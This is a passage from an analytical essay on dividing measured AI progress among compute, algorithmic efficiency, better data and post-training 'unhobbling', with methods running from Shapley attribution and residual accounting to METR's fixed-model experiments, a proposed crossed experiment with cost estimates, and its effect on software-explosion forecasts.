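Every row adds up to 50 and uses the same four scores. If we add compute first, it raises the score from 10 to 30, and chain-of-thought adds the remaining 30 points of the gain. If we add chain-of-thought first, it adds nothing, and we attribute all 50 points to compute. Depending on the order, a forecaster could correctly report that unhobbling caused 60% of the progress or none of it.

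The order in which things happened does not settle how to divide the credit. Developers scaled up models before chain-of-thought became popular, which favours the first row. But someone could have written a chain-of-thought prompt for GPT-2 in 2019, and the credit would then have moved to compute, even though the technique and the final model would have been the same. Usually, both causes also grow together over several years, so neither comes first.

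Another approach is to remove each cause from the final model. Without chain-of-thought it would lose 30 points, and without the extra compute it would lose 50. These losses add up to 80 points, although total progress was only 50. Gundlach and colleagues' ablations work this way. The separate gains from the four components they reverted added up to 0.55 OOMs, but the joint gain was only 0.12. Removal shows how much the final model's performance depends on each cause, but the results aren't shares of a total.

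### Shapley values

The last row of the table is a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players who contributed to it. One adds the causes in every possible order, records how much the result improves when each cause arrives, and averages over the orders. Two causes have two orders and three have six. With *f* for the score, and each bracket showing whether compute and then chain-of-thought is present (1) or absent (0), the credit to compute is:

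½ [*f*(1,0) − *f*(0,0)] + ½ [*f*(1,1) − *f*(0,1)] = ½ (30 − 10) + ½ (60 − 10) = 35

In the example, compute alone adds 20 points, chain-of-thought alone adds none, and another 30 appear only when both are present. The method splits those 30 points equally. It is the only method that meets four conditions: the shares always add up to the total, two causes with identical effects receive equal credit, a cause that never changes the result receives nothing, and shares calculated for separate results can be added together.

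Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied it to image classification. They fitted an equation to 124 models that predicts accuracy from a model's training compute, the number of training images and its release date, which stands in for the quality of algorithms. To compare two models, they replaced the older one's date, compute and data with the newer one's, one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. They then averaged the predicted improvement from each factor across the orders. Epoch AI summarises the result as about 45% of the improvement coming from compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from data.

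The shares vary a good deal between pairs of models:

| Models compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | No increase |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms contributed more in the early years, and compute contributed more in the later ones. The 45–45–10 split is therefore specific to the period it covers, and applying it to the next few years assumes that compute, data and algorithms will keep growing in the same proportions.

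### What an average leaves open

Shapley shares also depend on the scale of measurement. In the worked example, compute gets 70% of the credit when scores are measured in percentage points. If we convert the scores to log-odds, a scale on which gains near 0% and 100% count for more, its share rises to 76%. Erdil and Besiroglu made the same conversion with their own data, and their shares barely changed.

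Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues divide the progress in language models since 2014 in two ways. In their extrapolation, physical compute grew about a million-fold and algorithmic efficiency 22,000-fold, so algorithms supplied about 42% of the orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute. When they used Shapley values to divide the improvement in predicting text, algorithms received only 5% to 40%, depending on the models compared. Calling both figures "the contribution of algorithms" hides the fact that the 42% is a share of an input and the 5% to 40% is a share of the resulting performance.

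Each cause's share also depends on how the causes are listed. Suppose the extra compute in the worked example is used for a larger model and more data, and neither helps without the other. If we list these as separate causes, there are six possible orders. Chain-of-thought adds its 30 points only in the two orders where it comes last, so its average falls from 15 points to 10. Splitting compute into two causes has cut unhobbling's share from 30% to 20%, even though the models are the same. Forecasters who divide progress into three parts can therefore get a different share for the same technique than those who divide it into five.

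Finally, the method needs a score for every combination of causes, including untried ones such as 2012 algorithms with 2022 compute. Erdil and Besiroglu took these scores from their fitted equation, which adds the effect of the date to the effect of compute. In that equation, better algorithms can shift the compute curve sideways but can't make it steeper, so it would tend to attribute a scale-dependent gain to the date even before the Shapley averaging began. Experiments like Gundlach and colleagues' can supply some of the missing combinations. But we can't tell from a Shapley share, or from a CEG, whether a gain belongs under unhobbling or efficiency.

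## Calling unexplained gains unhobbling afterwards

Shapley values divide a gain among causes that a forecaster has already listed. Often some of the gain is left over after subtracting the measured causes, and the forecaster has to name this residual. Unhobbling is a convenient name because it covers so many techniques that one of them will usually seem to fit.

### The error in a remainder

Suppose models improved by 5 OOMs over some period, with 2 OOMs from compute and an estimated 1.5 from efficiency. The remaining 1.5 OOMs are then attributed to unhobbling. If the efficiency estimate could be wrong by 1 OOM in either direction, the remainder could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 OOMs, or a factor of about 3 to about 300. The data show only that efficiency and unhobbling add up to 3 OOMs, and the forecaster has not yet learned anything about prompts, scaffolds or RLHF.

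The total is also uncertain, because researchers estimate it by dividing the gain in test scores by the gain expected from one OOM of compute. Suppose scores rose by 50 points and an OOM of compute is worth 10 points. The total is then 5 OOMs. If an OOM is worth 8 points instead, the total is 6.25 and the remainder rises to 2.75. If it is worth 12 points, the total is about 4.2 and the remainder falls to 0.7. Subtracting the highest efficiency figure from that smaller total gives a remainder of −0.3 OOMs, which would mean that RLHF, chain-of-thought and tools had made models worse. A forecaster who got a negative remainder would look for a mistake, but a positive remainder can contain an equally large mistake and still look reasonable.

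### How economists treated their residual

Economists had this problem in the 1950s, when they found that growth in labour and capital explained little of the growth in output. Griliches (1998) writes in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* that the size of the unexplained residual embarrassed the pioneers, and Moses Abramovitz called it "a measure of our ignorance". Attributing the residual to technical change turned a gap in economists' understanding into what Griliches calls "an intellectual asset". In a passage quoted in *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, Robert Solow used "technical change" as shorthand for "any kind of shift in the production function", meaning any change in the output that the same inputs yield, so better-educated workers would count even if nobody had invented anything.

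Later economists broke the residual into named causes and measured each one. Edward Denison, for example, estimated education's contribution from its effect on earnings. Others estimated the effects of better capital and of research and development. Griliches reports that the effect of research was real, but too small to account for most of the residual.

Some of the residual also depended on how statisticians measured output. Until 1986, the US national accounts treated computer prices as constant. A new index that adjusted for quality improvements showed them falling by about 15% a year or more. This revision accounted for about a third of the apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity in the 1980s, although it did not affect actual production. A new set of benchmarks can similarly change measured AI progress, and a forecaster who calculates unhobbling by subtraction will then get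 a different answer for the same models.

### The June 2025 audit

A June 2025 audit compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with a year of public data. It found compute, efficiency and unhobbling all roughly on track, and put unhobbling at about 0.56 OOMs a year against a target of 0.5.

The auditor collected results published between June 2024 and May 2025, including some failures, and sorted them into training methods and methods applied at inference, rather than calculating unhobbling by subtraction. One of the largest gains came from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with reinforcement learning. The audit describes this as a 4.5-fold jump with no extra pre-training compute. But 4.5 is a ratio of scores, not a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is a ratio of amounts of compute. Converting the rise into a CEG requires knowing how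 many points each OOM of pre-training compute adds on this test, which the audit doesn't estimate. The gain would be about 2.8 OOMs if each added 20 points, and 1.4 if each added 40.

From results like these, the auditor judged that training methods typically give a factor of 2 to 5, and that inference methods give another 1 to 3 when they work. "Stacking the median effects" then suggests 0.56 OOMs a year. The midpoints of those ranges, 3.5 and 2, multiply to 7, or 0.85 OOMs. The auditor doesn't explain how the ranges lead to 0.56, and concedes in a footnote that stacking gains is "unrigorous". The audit's more cautious range is 0.2 to 0.9 OOMs a year. Over four years, that is a factor of between about 6 and about 4,000, so few outcomes could have counted against the forecast.

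A worse problem with the target is that Aschenbrenner didn't set it. The audit quotes him as expecting unhobbling to add about half an OOM a year. In the chapter where he counts the OOMs, he gives that rate for compute and for efficiency, but he gives no rate for unhobbling and leaves it out of the sum. The audit's own summary is also inconsistent. It lists three drivers that each add half an OOM a year, which would make 1.5, but gives their total as about one, which is the total for compute and efficiency alone.

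The agreement between 0.5 and 0.56 is very weak evidence that unhobbling proceeded as forecast. The audit's forecast figure of half an OOM a year is one person's reading of Aschenbrenner's vague remark that the gains from unhobbling were of roughly similar magnitude to the other two. That reading is fair, but the 0.56 it is compared with depends on the same person's judgement about which techniques to include.

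The audit's efficiency figure shows how easily an error elsewhere could end up in a residual. The auditor multiplied factors for better optimisers, mixture-of-experts and better data to get a total between 3.5 and 10, then spread this over "the 15 months since GPT-4" to get 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 27 months before the audit, and some of the evidence dates from late 2024 or after. Over 27 months, the same factors give only about 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year. Anyone who had calculated unhobbling by subtracting the audit's efficiency rate would have to raise their estimate by 0.2 to 0.4 OOMs a year after correcting the date.

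### The acceleration of 2024

People may also be tempted to explain a change in the pace of progress after the fact. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best scores on its Capabilities Index, which builds on Ho, Denain and colleagues' combined scale. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The data cover 149 models, but the fit depends on only the 17 that set a new record. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion.

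Epoch AI notes that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. However, the dates don't fit well with attributing the extra 7 points a year to unhobbling. The best estimate for the break is 8 April 2024, and the 90% interval ends on 19 August, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September. In the same data, the record had already risen from 126.6 in February, with Claude 3 Opus, to 132.3 in May, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, neither of which was a reasoning model. The scores are uncertain enough, though, that the true rise could be much smaller.

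This mismatch doesn't rule out reasoning models as the main cause, because the method requires the two lines to meet. If reasoning models produced a sudden jump of 3 points in September and faster progress from then on, the steeper line would start 3 points above the old one. It rises about 7 points a year faster than the old line, so if extended backwards it would meet that line around five months earlier, in April.

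Epoch AI's later study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for such a jump. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of them, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study might have missed a change.

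The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easiest. This makes reasoning models a much better candidate explanation than the date alone does. But Epoch AI also points out that, within the same few months, developers scaled up inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. The effects of these changes can't be separated by timing, and at least the first change is an increase in compute.

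Pre-training loss can help test whether better base models caused the acceleration. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 base models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. There is no sign of a break in the trend in 2024, which suggests that better base models weren't the cause, at least at OpenAI. The evidence is limited because loss doesn't reflect many of the benefits of better data, and several of the record-setting models came from other companies.

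From February 2026, OpenAI's loss fell about seven times faster. A forecaster who had learned from 2024 to attribute every acceleration to unhobbling could easily misattribute one that began in pre-training.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Other writers give the same unexplained gains a different name. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) objects to calling all gains not explained by compute "algorithmic progress". Millidge thinks much of this progress comes from better training data, and wants forecasters to count compute, algorithms and data separately. Epoch AI also concedes that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer when it includes data.

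Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3's developers used a larger dataset with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what benchmarks test. Gains from better data are easy to attribute to something else because there is usually no similar model trained on the older kind of data to compare against. For example, nobody released a model of GPT-4's size trained on data like GPT-3's, so nobody can measure how much worse it would have been.

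Millidge compares the newer models to a child whose parents have drilled them for an exam, and the older ones to an equally bright child with no preparation. Aschenbrenner's comparison was with a person who gets a scratchpad but knows no more mathematics than before. Both comparisons explain a higher score without any increase in natural ability, but only Millidge's involves teaching new knowledge.

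The two explanations overlap most in post-training. Millidge accepts that reinforcement learning with checkable answers was a major algorithmic advance, but says it depended on good datasets and on base models that already succeeded some of the time. Developers now pay experts to write questions and worked reasoning, and build practice environments that include close copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb. If an agent gets better at shopping online after training on such a copy, forecasters can attribute the gain from that same training run to either unhobbling or better data.

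Millidge offers no detailed evidence and calls the argument "theoretically just vibes". Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenues of around $1 billion, which Millidge believes came mostly from labelling data for AI developers, but spending on data doesn't show how much the data helped. Millidge proposes testing the argument by training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports a similar experiment at a small scale. In that experiment, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain.

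That result supports Millidge on pre-training but leaves the question open for post-training. To test the unhobbling explanation, researchers would have to apply recent post-training to an old base model and measure how much of the gain appeared. If most of it appeared after a little training, the old model probably had much of the ability already. If it appeared only after training on large amounts of new material, the gain would be better described as coming from data.

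### Whether unhobbling can be wrong

Aschenbrenner describes GPT-4 as a smart high-schooler and attributes most of its limitations to hobbling. One critic of *Situational Awareness* objected that this means no evidence could count against the claim. If someone finds a task that a high-schooler can do and GPT-4 can't, Aschenbrenner can answer that GPT-4 has the raw intelligence but is hobbled. The critic calls this a "soft retreat" from the claim that AI is at a high-schooler's level to the claim that it could be if someone unhobbled it.

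The critic also called the OOM (a factor of ten) a made-up unit, on the grounds that Aschenbrenner applies the term to compute, to improvements in algorithms and to capability itself, and that his charts don't make clear which one they show.

A commenter replied that each of the three causes has a definite unit, which for unhobbling is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). The commenter agreed that estimates of unhobbling were "hand-wavy", but said this didn't make unhobbling unreal. The critic accepted that chain-of-thought and scaffolding improve models, but saw no reason to think the improvements were exponential. The critic also maintained that the three causes together could not be measured.

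The commenter is right that a unit exists, namely compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Davidson and colleagues used it to measure techniques, and Eli and Joel tried to forecast future gains in it. The critic's complaint still fairly describes Aschenbrenner's argument, since he gives no total for unhobbling in CEG. Many agents also have no CEG.

The unhobbling forecast in Situational Awareness could prove wrong, so the charge that unhobbling can't be wrong is too strong in that case. In June 2024, the essay said that models couldn't yet use a computer as people do, mostly didn't think before answering, and couldn't work alone on a task for days. Aschenbrenner expected developers to fix all three, and he suggested that "a small amount of RL" might teach a model to correct its own errors and make plans. He also said that if the forecast failed, progress would be stuck at "merely expert chatbots".

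Developers made progress on all three. OpenAI released o1-preview three months later. By early 2025, it had a computer-using agent that scored 87% on one benchmark of web tasks and 58% on another. The time horizon that METR measures rose from about 5 minutes for the original GPT-4 to nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, although the interval for the later figure runs from about 2 to 20 hours. Aschenbrenner named these changes in advance, so he did not fit the label to them afterwards.

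The forecast doesn't establish that GPT-4 already had the necessary abilities. Aschenbrenner himself thought that agents would probably need somewhat better base models, and they got them. The critic's objection therefore still applies when someone uses hobbling to excuse what a model can't do today. That explanation is testable only if someone names the missing technique and tries it on the same model.

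### Holding the model fixed

METR did this with GPT-4. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming, simple hacking exercises and questions that required web research. It gave every agent up to 500,000 tokens per task, well beyond the point where more tokens helped. METR compared only versions that it believed shared a base model, so it left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different one.

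With a basic scaffold, the base model completed 5% of the tasks. Aschenbrenner gives 20% for the version OpenAI first released, and METR measured 30% for the June 2023 version. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a reward model, which chose the most promising of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%.

Aschenbrenner reports the rise from 20% to nearly 40% as a single step, but METR's figures divide it into two parts. About 10 of the 18 percentage points came from OpenAI's later post-training, and 8 came from METR's own additions. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, so the figures are good evidence of a gain from post-training but not from scaffolding.

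METR also found that OpenAI's post-training raised the score by about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did with METR's best scaffold. If GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train, as outside estimates suggest, post-training had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of very roughly 10 on these tasks. However, the two models differ in more than compute. METR had also tuned its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4, which may have exaggerated the gap between the models and made post-training look less valuable by comparison.

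Other features of the experiment probably exaggerated the benefit of post-training. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so some of the jump from 5% could reflect poor prompting. For some groups of tasks, it also checked that an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo could succeed at least occasionally before including them, which favours tasks that reveal differences between agents. Researchers could reduce both problems with more work, but they can improve a residual estimate of unhobbling only by improving every other estimate in the account.

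Comparing models at equal pre-training loss is a weaker version of the same control. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of an article by Kaplan, gives Anthropic's scores for three Claude models with almost the same loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, its successor (informally 3.6) scored 133, and 3.7, the first with extended thinking, scored 140. The largest step came with reasoning training, as one would expect if that training caused much of the gain. But two base models can have the same loss and still differ in what they learned, so better data could account for some of the 10-point gain.

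Even a perfect control can show only which change caused a gain. Pachocki describes the methods that developers add to pre-training as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pre-training, which is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of unhobbling. METR's result and Anthropic's scores are compatible with both that view and the view that post-training taught the models new skills.

### What a non-circular claim needs

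To avoid circularity, a claim about unhobbling needs a named technique, a predicted size and a controlled comparison. Before seeing any results, a forecaster might predict that reasoning training will add 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs on a given set of benchmarks, compared with the same base model without it. A gain of 0.1 OOMs would then count against the forecast, and the forecaster couldn't make up the difference by pointing to a new scaffold released in the meantime. The comparison also has to report inference compute, or a gain from longer answers could be mistaken for a gain from training.

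METR's experiment has the named techniques and the control, but METR didn't predict how large the gains would be. Aschenbrenner named techniques in advance, but the closest he came to predicting the size of a gain was suggesting that 4 orders of magnitude of extra thinking might be worth 3 orders of magnitude of pre-training. That suggestion assumed that language models behave like programs that play Hex.

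Suppose a controlled test finds that reasoning training is worth 0.8 ± 0.3 OOMs. In the account with a total of 5 OOMs, compute contributes 2, efficiency 1.5 and reasoning training 0.8, which leaves 0.7. The efficiency figure must exclude reasoning training, as a loss-based figure does, or the same gain will be subtracted twice. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the remainder is √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1 OOM, so the remainder could easily be zero. The entry for reasoning training is uncertain by only 0.3 OOMs because it no longer depends on the efficiency estimate. The remaining 0.7 should stay labelled as unexplained until someone traces it to a cause.

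## Other ways to divide progress, and what they do to forecasts

Much of this difficulty comes from the categories. A forecaster can merge efficiency with unhobbling, divide progress into categories that are easier to observe, or track capabilities without assigning causes. The choice matters most for forecasts of what happens when AI systems take over AI research.

### One category for software

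Epoch AI's Anson Ho uses a single category, software progress, for every reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers, better data, and the first reasoning models. Measuring it requires a capability score for each model and its total training compute, including post-training. With a single category, researchers don't have to decide whether RLHF drew out an ability or created one, and they can't count RLHF under two headings.

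Ho's best guess of tenfold a year is a judgement. He starts from the published estimates, which mostly come out at several-fold a year despite relying on different methods, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. Amodei's figure is similar. Ho also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took the same amount of compute to train. The newer model does far better on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, and the difference implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Ho adjusts his guess upward because he thinks the published estimates don't fully capture post-training. He lowers it only slightly to account for developers tuning models for benchmarks, because the models do generalise to some extent.

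Ho's 80% interval runs from 2x to 50x a year, which over four years is 1.2 to 6.8 OOMs, with a midpoint of 4. Merging the categories removes the need to sort improvements between them, but progress is still just as hard to measure, and Ho says his number might change from one day to the next.

The merged figure also hides things a forecaster may need to know. It leaves out thinking time, so a model's gain from writing ten times as many tokens looks like a pure software improvement. It combines gains from new methods with gains from old methods that have become more valuable at larger scale. It also includes savings from distillation, which don't make the best models more capable.

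The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses a similarly broad heading, algorithmic advances, for both efficiency gains and methods that give models new capabilities. Readers who take "algorithmic" to mean only efficiency will misread the heading.

The same ambiguity affects a statement by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he credits it for the low training compute of most of the year's Claude models. There are two reasons to think his term includes post-training, though this is not settled. First, the compute figure includes reinforcement learning, so if compute and algorithms are the only two causes, any gain from reinforcement learning beyond what its compute explains must count as algorithmic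 progress. Second, Kaplan's examples include Claude models that improved at almost constant pre-training loss.

On the broad reading, efficiency and unhobbling together contributed more than compute. That fits Ho's estimate of tenfold a year, since training compute was growing about fourfold a year. On the narrow reading, pre-training efficiency alone contributed more than compute. That would conflict with the loss-based estimate of about threefold a year, unless Anthropic's compute grew more slowly than the industry's or its methods improved faster.

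### Pre-training, post-training and inference

Progress can also be divided by the stage at which it happens. This requires measuring each base model's loss, its scores before and after post-training, and its scores at several thinking budgets. Developers can record all of these without deciding which abilities a base model already has.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's loss data that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. In that data, pre-training loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models came out almost three years apart.

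"Almost entirely" is probably too strong. Loss misses much of the benefit of better data, so some of that progress may have come from pre-training. The loss data may also have faults. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. Ord suspects the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits it measured loss on a small amount of text.

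*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the losses behind Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, and GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876. A regulator who banned models with losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan thinks loss tends to give a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum.

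In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall much faster, but Radar Digital reports that indicators of capability did not speed up as much. Researchers disagree about why. A forecaster who divides progress by stage would record a very large gain in pre-training but have no fixed rate for converting it into capability.

Pre-training and post-training may not happen in order. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both resume pre-training on existing models. If so, "before post-training" doesn't refer to a single point in a model's history.

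### What developers pay for

A company's accountants would instead divide progress into training compute, inference compute, data and research labour. Anthropic takes a step towards this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it proposes to report how it allocates its compute, along with how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its AI agents.

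Spending is easier to observe than efficiency, at least from inside a company, and a forecaster can project it from budgets and chip orders. Spending on different inputs can also be added together without converting it into OOMs. If a developer spends $20 million on a training run and $5 million on data, the total is $25 million regardless of how much the data improved the model.

But the amount spent on something doesn't measure how much it contributed to progress. Chain-of-thought prompting cost almost nothing to invent and needed no training, so it would hardly appear in an account based on spending. Data would be a large item however much it helped, because OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions on data-related costs, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

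The categories also start to merge once AI does part of the work. Suppose a developer has a thousand copies of a model write and check practice problems for the next one. The developer pays for inference compute, gets data, and replaces research labour that would have done the same job, so an accountant could enter the cost under any of the three. If AI takes over most research, inference compute will largely replace labour, and a falling labour share will then be a poor measure of how much research is being done.

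### Tracking capability alone

Forecasters can also extrapolate a measure of capability, such as METR's time horizon or Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, without attributing progress to particular causes. Neither measure requires knowing a model's training compute, so forecasters can include models whose developers publish almost nothing about how they made them.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, the record would rise from o3's 147 in April 2025 to about 167 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI tested that month, scored 166. A straight line through recent scores may well predict next year's best score better than any account of what causes progress.

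A single line hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index by two points and set a record on the index's mathematics version, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on the software engineering version. Forecasters also can't use the line to answer "what if" questions, such as what would happen if compute stopped growing, because the trend includes whatever compute contributed.

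METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), part of a dispute in November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research.

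*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, offers another explanation. nostalgebraist attributes the doubling of the frontier's pace in 2024 to a doubling at OpenAI, which set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year, but a very similar one in late 2025. People explain OpenAI's speed-up by reasoning training, since coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused it. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up, a year or so later, shouldn't have the same cause.

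The capability trend is compatible with both explanations, but they lead to different forecasts. If large-scale reasoning training caused the speed-up, it could be a one-time change, and Anthropic might continue at the new pace. If AI research assistants caused it, better models should produce better assistants and the pace should keep rising. Anthropic had released a model with extended thinking in early 2025, well before its progress sped up, so nostalgebraist's explanation works only if the company scaled up this training later. METR saw internal evidence that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

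### A crossed experiment

Most of these disputes continue because researchers can only study the models that developers chose to build. Ho notes that researchers can't tell from such records, for example, how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the methods of its day. Researchers could create the missing combinations in an experiment. They would take an old and a new base model with the same pre-training compute, apply old post-training to one copy of each and new post-training to another, and test the four resulting models at several thinking budgets.

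The scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Base model | Post-training | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| Old | New | 36 | 46 | 50 |
| New | Old | 40 | 43 | 43 |
| New | New | 48 | 64 | 72 |

With the old post-training, the new base model scores 10 points higher than the old one at 1,000 tokens. This is the benefit of better pre-training, and because the two models used equal compute, it is an efficiency gain in the ordinary sense. On the old base model, the new post-training adds 6 points at 1,000 tokens and 14 at 10,000, which Aschenbrenner would call unhobbling.

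Comparing scores along a row shows the benefit of thinking time. On the old base, using ten times as many tokens adds 2 points with the old post-training and 10 with the new. So 8 of those 10 points require both the new training and the extra tokens. The analyses of Claude 3.7 Sonnet lack this comparison. A model with the old post-training may stop early, so the researchers would have to prompt it to continue, or have it use the tokens to generate several answers and take a vote.

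At 10,000 tokens, the score rises by 32 points from the top row to the bottom one. The new base alone adds 11 and the new post-training alone adds 14. The remaining 7 appear only when both are present, and nothing in the experiment justifies crediting them to either one. A forecaster could therefore report post-training's contribution as 14 to 21 points and explain that the range comes from those 7 points.

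Developers often add worked reasoning near the end of pre-training, so the new base should come from a checkpoint before that point. Otherwise it will already contain part of the new post-training. The post-training data shouldn't include answers written by a stronger model, unless the researchers want to count distillation. Researchers should report the compute used in each post-training run and put equal effort into tuning the old and new methods.

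Adding Millidge's proposed test of old and new architectures on old and new data would separate the effects of algorithms and data in pre-training, but it would require four base models instead of two. Varying the amount of post-training data as well would help distinguish elicitation from new learning.

### What the experiment would cost

The price depends mainly on whether suitable base models already exist. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 cost around $1 million, so applying new post-training to two existing models of that size would cost about $2 million. The older kind of post-training would add little. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues on a model with 8 billion parameters took 100,000 GPU-hours, so two such runs would cost $400,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

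Testing is cheap by comparison. Four models answering 1,000 questions at each of the three budgets would generate at most 444 million tokens, which would cost about $4,400 at $10 per million tokens. Long agentic tasks would cost more.

Existing base models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen3, were rarely trained with the same amount of compute, so a clean comparison would require training new ones. Epoch AI's illustration of pre-training costs uses a figure of $20 million per model. At that price, two models would cost $40 million and four $80 million. Most academic groups could not afford that, but it would be a modest expense for a leading developer.

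Converting points into OOMs would take more training runs. To find out how much compute the old methods need to match the new ones, researchers might have to train an old-style model with ten times the compute, for another $200 million. They could instead train a new-style model with a tenth of the compute for another $2 million, but this can give a different answer.

In a November 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, Ho and Whitfill argued that experiments were the best way to improve the evidence. In his February 2026 essay on software progress, Epoch AI's Ho suggests ablations at larger scales, estimates of software progress in post-training, and tests of how a shortage of compute affects progress. He also wants Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments repeated at larger scales, with the gains from data and post-training measured directly. The crossed design would cover post-training, but it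 wouldn't show how much research slows when researchers have less compute for experiments, which matters for the forecasts below.

### Returns to AI research

Some forecasters expect a software explosion once AI can do AI research. AI systems would improve their own software, which would make them more capable or more numerous, and progress would speed up even with a fixed stock of chips. In many models of this process, the outcome depends on a parameter *r*, the returns to research. If total research effort to date doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^*r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each doubling of effort then more than doubles efficiency, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

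A common estimate, which Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out, is:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

How progress is divided affects forecasts through the numerator of *r*. Ho reports that earlier estimates of *r* used the loss-based rate of threefold a year, which excludes post-training. If research inputs grow fivefold a year, that rate gives an *r* of log 3 / log 5, or 0.68, and no explosion. Ho's tenfold rate gives log 10 / log 5, or 1.43, and an explosion. The change from 3 to 10 raises *r* by a factor of only about 2.1, because the formula uses the logarithms of these rates, although Ho describes the correction as several-fold.

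A forecaster who makes this change should also check which inputs the denominator covers. The tenfold rate includes gains from data and reinforcement learning environments, so the inputs should include the people and compute that produced those gains. If those inputs grew faster than the number of algorithm researchers, the old denominator is too small and 1.43 is too high. Ho adds that he doesn't know how fast software progress was before the recent rise of post-training. Combining a recent rate of progress with an older rate of input growth could produce almost any value of *r*.

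Accounting for scale-dependent gains lowers the estimate of *r*, because developers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't repeat the part of past progress that came from growing compute. Holding compute fixed cut the progress implied by Gundlach and colleagues' original results from 4.3 OOMs to 2.2. If the same ratio applied to Ho's rate, *r* would fall from 1.43 to 0.73, almost back to its starting value.

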